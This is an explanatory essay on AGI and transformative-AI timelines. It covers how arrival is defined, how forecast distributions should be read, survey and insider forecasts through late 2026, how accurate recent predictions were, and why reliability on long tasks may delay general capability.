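# AGI timelines under uncertainty and what changes if transformative AI takes decades

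## What AGI timelines forecast and how to read them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, companies and professional forecasters have published many estimates of when it will arrive, called timelines, which range from next year to the next century. This spread is a practical problem because many decisions take years to produce results. A utility that plans a power plant today expects to sell electricity from it for decades. A legislature may need several years to pass a law and set up the agency that enforces it. A student who starts a doctorate expects the skill to still be useful at the end. Some of these efforts will finish too late to matter if AGI arrives in 2028, but anyone who holds back for fear of that will have given up a great deal unnecessarily if it arrives in 2060.

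A second term, transformative AI, is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. It means AI that changes civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. AGI and transformative AI could arrive together or many years apart, and forecasters do not always say which one they are predicting.

### What counts as arrival

The most demanding thresholds cover all human work, including physical work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. Others forecast when machines could take over every occupation on the same terms. Both groups were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047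 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years, although the two dates ought to be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the change of wording moved the answer by most of a lifetime. People who got the occupations question had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and thinking about real jobs may have made the obstacles more vivid. Some may also have predicted actual adoption, despite the instructions.

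Other forecasters leave physical work out. In *AI Timelines* (2023), Habryka asked three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy gave 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40. They also discussed when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023, a much more distant milestone.

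The Automated Coder is a far narrower milestone, since it concerns only one profession at one kind of firm. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario whose lead author was Kokotajlo. An AI company reaches the milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than its coding AI. Forecasters are interested in it mainly because AI that writes AI companies' software might speed up AI research.

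Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, defines his threshold by AI's consequences. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a spring 2026 essay, he sets it at the point when AI could take over from humanity if its aims were hostile, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold as a deadline because people generally want their plans to produce results before the world changes that much, and plans that mature afterwards are likely to go wrong.

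One person can therefore give different dates for different milestones without contradiction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder as mid-2028. Ord reported that spring that Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. Erdil's dates are further apart. His *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gives a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, so roughly 2045. But he forecast that US economic growth would pass 5% a year in 2055 to 2060, according to a *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. Automating remote work could still leave people doing physical jobs such as wiring houses and lifting patients, and Erdil expects routine physical tasks to be harder for machines than mathematics or code.

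### Why a vague threshold can still be useful

None of these definitions is precise enough to settle every dispute. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the policy writer Dean Ball suggested that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met or nearly met this standard, Cotra and others disagreed, as she recounted in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She thinks such arguments are unproductive, and in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) she proposes a different milestone: a population of AIs that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without any humans.

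Ord is more relaxed about vagueness. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, which hikers can see from the valley. As they climb, a faint haze thickens, then thins and disappears. They could not agree at any step that they had just entered the cloud, yet they were plainly inside it at some point and above it later. Thinking of it as a cloud still helped them prepare, because they knew to rope themselves together for the poor visibility and pack cameras for the view from the top. A vague concept can be useful for planning from far off even if it is a poor test of whether one has arrived. Ord thinks we are already in the haze at the cloud's edge. He notes that a February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing AI should already count as AGI, though his own bar is somewhat higher.

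The comparison works for planning, but it doesn't help anyone score a forecast, which requires a more precise definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even with this definition, the institute asked its panel when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than when one would exist.

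Vague probabilities cause as much trouble as vague thresholds. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that "we expect" powerful AI, with abilities at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets "we expect" as a chance of about 50%, and powerful AI as AI that could automate virtually all AI research and development and most white-collar work that people can do remotely. Without such an interpretation, readers couldn't tell what would count against Anthropic's forecast or how surprised to be if it failed. The essay's own estimate of the chance is around 6%.

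### A timeline is a distribution

A properly stated timeline is a probability distribution over years. F(t) is the chance that AI has reached the threshold by year t. The median is the year F(t) passes 50%, and the mode is the most likely year of arrival, when F(t) rises fastest. The 80% interval runs from the year F(t) passes 10% to the year it passes 90%. This leaves a 10% chance that AI reaches the threshold before the interval and a 10% chance that it does so after the interval or never.

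These distributions nearly always have a peak fairly soon and a long tail of later dates. This is partly because AGI cannot arrive in the past, while there is no limit on how late it could arrive. A reply on the AI Futures Project blog adds that computing power and the research workforce will probably grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed covers more calendar time at later dates.

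Changing a single assumption can extend the late tail of a forecast by many years. Many models rely on the time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR measures time horizons, and its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points to one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing that parameter alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since tried two other measures, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers and the revenue of the leading AI company. Both produced dates close to the original method's, which the project's forecasters found somewhat reassuring, though they still describe themselves as very uncertain.

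Kokotajlo's distribution is a useful example because he is among the best-known advocates of short timelines. The version Ord reported in spring 2026 is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The distribution therefore stretches much further after the median than before it, with three years between the 10% and 50% points and more than twenty between the 50% and 90% points.

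Ord also divided the distribution by US presidential term:

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival in the term | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| All later terms | 24% | – |

Of the 24% in the last row, about 10 points lie more than 25 years out. (Ord speaks of "transformative AI" when he gives this split, although the distribution he is dividing is for AI that equals top experts. By his own account those are different thresholds, and his median for transformative AI is 2038. The slip shows how easily the labels slide even for someone who has warned against it.)

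Suppose a newspaper or a minister's adviser reports only the median, saying that Kokotajlo expects AGI in four years. Ord thinks almost everyone would take that to mean between three and five years. Counted from spring 2026, that window falls entirely within the next presidential term, and Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 35% chance that AGI arrives in that term. So most readers would expect an outcome that Kokotajlo himself thought at least 65% likely not to happen. The median also leaves out a one-in-ten chance of arrival within a year, which might justify emergency measures now, and a one-in-ten chance of a wait beyond 25 years, which might justify founding a university department. Ord suggests a blunter and much more accurate summary for policymakers, which is that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, that it could be next year or six presidential terms away, and that there is a one-in-five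 chance it falls outside even that range.

A single published date also becomes outdated as forecasters revise their estimates. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median was later than 2027, and the scenario illustrated how an early arrival might go. Much of the press still treated 2027 as a prediction. When the group revised its estimates around the turn of 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* presented the change as a postponement. A few months later, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Shifts of a year or two are small compared with an interval more than twenty years wide, and they are normal for a forecaster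 who keeps taking in evidence.

Some people who argue publicly about timelines may hold compatible views. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, meaning that the chance is large enough to worry about, while another says that ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three. Ord points out that both statements are true on his own distribution, which gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years.

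### How "long" timelines became short

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025), a post by the policy researcher and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, describes the debate before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. People with short timelines said there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should begin because preparing might take that long. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30 years and thought preparing was a waste of effort. Toner mentions an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By 2025, many people in the "long" camp were saying it was 10 to 20 years away.

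A 20-year estimate once supported the case for starting work immediately. The same estimate now sounds cautious, but research fields and treaties still take as long to develop, so a sceptic who holds it can still have reason to start now.

Toner's observation holds best for people close to the AI industry. A reader of Toner's post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a roomful of computational physicists had recently laughed at the idea that AI might soon do their jobs, and one had answered "not in our lifetimes". Erdil, whose 20-year median makes him a conservative among AI forecasters, notes that the economist William Nordhaus still thinks more than 100 years is possible. Here, early arrival means transformative AI within about five years, and late arrival means after twenty years or more. Much of today's "long" camp falls between the two.

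### Three ways for AI to be late

Transformative AI could come late because the research is slow. In that case, no laboratory can build a system that meets the threshold, however much it spends and whatever the law allows.

It could also come late if the technology spreads slowly through firms, public bodies and households after its invention, a process called diffusion. The system exists, but most work goes on much as before. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded that July, Ord likens a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who may be the ablest applicant for any job but would still start at entry level, without the relationships, trust or memory of past crises that senior posts require. He guesses that such a system would take from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

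Governments could also delay transformative AI on purpose. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society found a compelling case for lifting it. Such a delay can end abruptly. Ord concedes that computing power might accumulate during a moratorium, leaving many developers just below the limit and ready to race once it lifted, though he thinks a long ban might also become normal and easier to keep.

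Most forecasts cover only some of this. Grace and colleagues asked about feasibility and told the respondents who estimated when tasks would be automated to assume no major disruption to science, so those answers leave out slow diffusion and most kinds of deliberate delay. Erdil's date for 5% growth includes diffusion, because AI affects growth statistics only when people use it. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in its second update of 2026 that it had never made clear whether its dates allowed for government intervention, and that some of its forecasters had made assumptions that conflicted with its documentation. Its dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They are estimates of when AI could reach a milestone, and predicting when it will requires adding an allowance for policy.

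## How widely forecast arrival dates differ

As of the end of 2026, the earliest forecasts are for 2027, while some medians fall in the second half of this century or later. The late dates tend to come from large surveys of experts, and the early ones mostly from small groups that watch AI companies closely. Part of the gap is due to different thresholds for what counts as arrival, but people who answer the same question also disagree by decades.

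### What large groups of experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked about AGI, which it defined as covering only non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

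The panellists were predicting when most of them would agree that AGI exists. This wording lets the institute resolve the question with a poll, but the answers then depend on what panellists expect of their colleagues as well as of AI. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 might answer 2040 because they think the others will need five years to accept it. Another might expect the panel to agree too early after seeing an impressive product.

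The panel's report originally presented one such answer as an ordinary probability. A discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel, records the correction. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI has most closely followed a scenario of rapid progress. An expert could expect this and still think the scenario very unlikely.

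The 2050 median also leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree on AGI this century. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% to account for this gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, the panel's overall median is around 2057 or 2058.

Even this is approximate, because the person in the middle on one question need not be in the middle on the other. Take three invented panellists:

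- The first gives AGI a 95% chance this century and, if it comes, a 70% chance of coming by 2050.
- The second gives 80% and 30%.
- The third gives 40% and 50%.

The panellists' individual answers imply chances of about 67%, 24% and 20% by 2050, so the median is 24%. Multiplying the median answers, 80% and 50%, would instead give 40%.

The same survey round suggests that many experts expect AI to have enormous effects without AGI. The institute asked about AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or above, but their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2040. The comparison is rough because it sets an average against a product of medians, but the gap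 is large enough to suggest that some panellists think AI could matter as much as agriculture before most of their colleagues would call it AGI.

AI researchers have given less stable answers. In the October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, they gave a 10% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For all occupations, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey one year before. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* later combined the two questions and found a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The essay recommends quoting that range instead of a median, which is sensible because a change of wording can move the median by decades.

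AI Impacts, the research project that runs these surveys, conducted another in December 2024. It published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The respondents had all published at top AI venues, but they answered before the progress of 2025 and 2026. One of their forecasts about mathematics had already proved wrong by the month the results were published.

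Selection could bias any such survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it. If that were the main source of error, the true dates would be later than the forecast ones. So far, though, the surveyed researchers have more often underestimated AI progress.

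### Forecasting from the speed-up in coding

Forecasters who extrapolate from conditions inside AI companies get much earlier dates. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple method for dating the Automated Coder. The method begins with the coding speed-up, which is how many times faster engineers at leading AI companies work with AI than without it. A speed-up of 1x means that AI contributes nothing, so the forecasters subtract one and assume that the remainder grows exponentially:

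u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is the speed-up today, d is the doubling time in months, and t is the number of months from now. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20x at the Automated Coder. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

None of the three inputs is easy to measure. For the present speed-up, Kokotajlo weighed an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4x against a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought its numbers were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in a study that might make them work without it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

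The doubling time is less certain. The figure from Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies that u − 1 doubled about every two months. But the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. Kokotajlo got a doubling time of about 3.5 months after correcting for an unusually strong new model, then settled on 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

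The table below shows which of these doubts affect the formula's result. Every row starts from mid-August 2026. The first uses Kokotajlo's medians, the second his lower bound for the present speed-up, and the third the 32x requirement from the project's full model. The 10-month doubling time in the last two rows is only illustrative.

| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
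|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 months | Early 2030 |
| 1.04x | 10 months | 20x | 89 months | January 2034 |

With a starting speed-up of 1.04x, AI's contribution today is 25 times smaller than Kokotajlo believes, but the date is only about two years later because exponential growth makes up the difference in fewer than five extra doublings. Even the most pessimistic row gives a date of 2034. The formula can produce a date decades away only if the doubling time becomes very long or growth stops being exponential, and nothing in the formula would cause either. Anyone who expects late arrival therefore has to dispute the trend rather than the size of today's speed-up.

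A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a different objection, that a tool that makes programmers 20 times faster still produces nothing without programmers. The forecasters replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so the speed-up is a fair proxy for how close AI is to doing all of it. The reader only partly agreed, because someone must still plan the software and set up the project, and asked for a direct measure of how well people who can't code now produce working software. That would be better evidence, but there is no data over time to extrapolate from yet.

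METR's rival model of February 2026 is simpler than the project's full model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. METR forecast that 99% of AI research and development would be automated around 2032. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, so the later date doesn't necessarily mean that METR and the project disagree about when coding will be automated.

The August forecasts assume that no government slows development down, yet they leave considerable room for delay. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, found that the full model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder (AI that fully replaces programmers at an AI company) by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, leaving a 20% chance that the Automated Coder will not have arrived by the later date.

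### The November revision

Less than three months later, the group moved its dates much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human research team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

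The main reason was METR's investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. The chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive of their August forecasts.

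凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, explains how well supported each number is. METR's central estimate of the acceleration is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about how hard the test questions are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The 1.7 depends on both the 1.9 and the 80%. The public can check the benchmark trend behind the 1.9, but far less public evidence supports the 80%, because Anthropic had much of the relevant material removed from the published report.

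With that input, the methods in the November update still give dates more than a year apart. The project's full model, restricted to the simulations that match the 1.7, gives a median of February 2027. Extrapolating AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. The February date deserves some suspicion because the model behind it had just been badly wrong, and the project could not yet explain why with confidence.

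Other close observers moved in the same direction, but not always as far. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was somewhat below 50%, and that some people were overreacting after months of paying too little attention. He also reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's median for AI that learns on the job as well as a person had been 2032.

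### Individuals, companies and a public forecasting site

Ord's forecast, published with Forethought in spring 2026, is one of the broadest. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Erdil, the best-known advocate of long timelines, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In 2023 he had put a very similar milestone 40 years away, so his estimate became almost two decades earlier in two years.

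Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians have moved even more. Lifland reconstructs both histories in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's earliest recorded probabilities, from 2018, suggest a median for AGI of about 2070. His median was roughly 2050 in early 2020, 2027 by the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035. In 2021 he was discounting short timelines because he thought the people drawn to AI safety were likely to be biased towards them. That was reasonable, but it contributed to a median 25 years later than his most recent one.

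The post was a response to press reports that had exaggerated the changes in early 2026. Several newspapers compared the group's old most likely year with its new median. They also attributed dates to Kokotajlo that came from Lifland's settings, which were the default on the project's website. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

Company leaders have given some of the earliest dates. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. The following month he said that powerful AI would almost certainly come by 2030. Anthropic's official forecast was similar, and Redwood Research gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

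On Metaculus, a website that pools the public's forecasts, the average predicted wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period, according to a chart that Ord reproduces. By 4 September 2026, two months before METR's findings about Anthropic appeared, the median forecast was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

| Forecast | When made | Threshold | Median | Spread |
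|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | October 2023 | Machines could do every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 2050 if before 2100, later 2050s overall | 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, if before 2100 |
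| Erdil | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | – |
| Ord | Spring 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |
| Metaculus | September 2026 | AGI, on the site's definition | February 2033 | – |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder, no slowdown | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, no slowdown | 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028, by method |

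### How good the recent forecasts were

Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that forecasters would have done quite well if they had expected what the leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months.

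Todd's own forecasts were too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also expected AI to score 23% on a test of competitive programming by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year earlier. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

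In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, and the median superforecaster said 3.5 hours. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May 2026, three days before it closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, so AI had already made most of the progress that the panellists expected by the end of the year.

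The least accurate forecast was about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054, some 29 years, to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven questions chosen in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow.

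A median doesn't show how likely the respondents thought such an early date was, but if the chance were the same every year, a median 29 years away would imply only about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. Others did little better. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially to solve one, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of those experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid success in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

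Forecasts of AI's wider effects have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. *AI 2027* has a similarly mixed record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August their group's estimate was 70–90%. The scenario has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which seems not to have happened. It forecast annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

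Company leaders' forecasts have done worse on some other lists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small unsigned website, had settled five well-known predictions by September and counted four as misses. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. Five cases are weak evidence, and the site favours bold predictions because it picks the most attention-grabbing ones. The results are still a reason not to treat Todd's finding as a general law about chief executives.

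### Whether disagreement justifies a broad timeline

Ord argues that the right response to all this disagreement is a broad timeline, one that gives serious weight both to the next few years and to dates decades away. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Intelligent, well-informed people disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive.
2. They are not simply ignoring the evidence, since nearly all of them have moved their dates earlier as AI improved.
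3. They draw on different fields and different rules of thumb, which no single person is well placed to judge.
4. Someone with a narrow timeline must therefore think it very unlikely that those who disagree see the matter more clearly. Between equals, that happens about half the time.
5. Many of the experts hold broad distributions themselves, so even choosing a favourite expert would not usually produce a narrow one.

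Experts who use different thresholds for AGI may forecast different dates without disagreeing. But Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil did disagree in 2023, when their median answers to the same question spanned 36 years. Ord suggests that averaging their three distributions is a reasonable approach.

The fourth premise is the weakest because it treats the experts as equally reliable, and Todd's scoring suggests that they aren't. If people who expected fast progress have repeatedly been right, their forecasts deserve more weight, which would move the average towards earlier dates.

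Suppose, as an invented example, that a forecaster who expects AGI early gives a 10% chance that it arrives after 2040, and one who expects it late gives 70%. Weighted equally, they imply a 40% chance. AI then solves a famous mathematics problem, which the early forecaster had given a 20% chance and the late one 4%. By Bayes' rule, the early forecaster now deserves five times the weight of the late one, and the chance of AGI after 2040 falls to 20%. A second, independent success to which they had given the same probabilities would make the ratio 25 to 1 and cut the chance to about 12%. Most of that 12% comes from the early forecaster's own doubt, which reweighting cannot remove. Ord's fifth premise therefore still gives his conclusion considerable support even if the fourth fails.

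The successes of 2025 and 2026 were also not independent. Todd says a big reason his early forecasts were too low was that nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster trend would last. The trend continued and raised scores in both mathematics and programming, so counting each benchmark as a separate success for the optimists would exaggerate what they have shown. Someone who always predicts fast progress will do well when progress is fast, whether or not they understand its causes well.

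Accuracy about the next 18 months also may not carry over to the date of AGI. Benchmarks measure tasks with clear answers, and a forecaster can be good at extrapolating benchmark scores without knowing how much of a lawyer's or a manager's job the benchmarks leave out. The record so far gives this some support. Forecasters who badly underestimated benchmark scores were right about GDP, and *AI 2027* did better on technical progress than on Chinese politics. Todd's rule for adjusting company leaders' promises is likewise based on promises about the next six months, and nobody has yet been able to test it on a ten-year promise.

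Forecasters who have tracked AI benchmarks and staff surveys well deserve extra weight on when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, because that milestone is close to what those sources already measure. They deserve much less extra weight on when every occupation will be automated, which also depends on robots, costs, and work that nobody has turned into a test.

Ord's conclusion about the shape of a timeline has held up better in 2026 than any particular median. The evidence since spring is a good reason to move probability towards the next few years, and someone who shared his distribution in spring should probably have an earlier median now. It is a weaker reason to stop assigning probability to later decades. Even Lifland and colleagues, writing days after METR's report and assuming that nobody slows development, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually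 everything will not exist by the end of 2027.

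## Why the last stretch to general capability may be the hardest

Anyone who still expects AGI to come late, after the progress of 2026, needs a reason to think the trend will falter first. A common one is that AI companies have done the easier part. If so, the last stretch, from AI that does many tasks well to AI that can do nearly all of them dependably, could take longer than all the progress so far. The argument goes roughly as follows:

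1. AI has improved most on tasks that are easy to check and rich in data, such as mathematics and programming.
2. Much of the remaining work is hard to check and leaves little data behind.
3. General capability requires nearly all of that remaining work.
4. The remaining distance may therefore take longer to cover than the distance covered so far.

### How well the premises hold up

Checking matters because companies train models by having a program score many attempts at a problem, then strengthening whatever led to success. A proof checker or a set of software tests can score millions of attempts, but no program can reliably score how well someone managed a team or calmed an angry client. The best-known measure of progress, METR's time horizon, has the same bias because it uses software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can grade. *Is there a half-life for the success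 rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) adds that agents in these tasks don't have to deal with other agents and face only loose limits on resources.

Progress has spread beyond these fields, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes similar exponential trends in other domains, although METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. AI has also improved at work that only people can grade. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July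 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). AI still fails about five projects in six, but a sixfold rise in nine months suggests that progress isn't limited to work that can be graded automatically.

Good evidence supports the second premise. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a review of failed attempts found that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information. METR later found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests grade the work. These findings can't show whether such work is inherently harder for AI or whether companies simply trained first on tasks that were cheap to train on. If the gap is mostly due to that training choice, companies can pay experts to grade messier work, and the gap should shrink as they do.

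The third premise is true of AGI by definition, but not of transformative AI. A system that can't read a crowded photograph might still double the rate of technological progress. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect late AGI than late transformative AI.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if progress doesn't accelerate enough to make up for the longer distance, and AI is already speeding up AI research. How long the last stretch might take depends on what makes it hard. The three main candidates are unreliability, missing abilities, and the slowdown from work that still needs a person.

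### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the result. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task only about 37% of the time, since 0.99 to the 100th power is about 0.37. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. To finish 99% of the time, it can make only about one mistake per 10,000 steps.

In May 2025 Ord turned this arithmetic into a model of AI agents. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting minutes by how long a skilled person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

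S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon. This works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The time horizon at any other success rate p is T₅₀ × ln(p)/ln(0.5), which makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% one and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it.

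A factor of 69 is only about six doublings. If horizons double every four months, AI reaches 99% reliability on a task about two years after it reaches 50%. Ord used the slower seven-month doubling time from the early data and got about four years.

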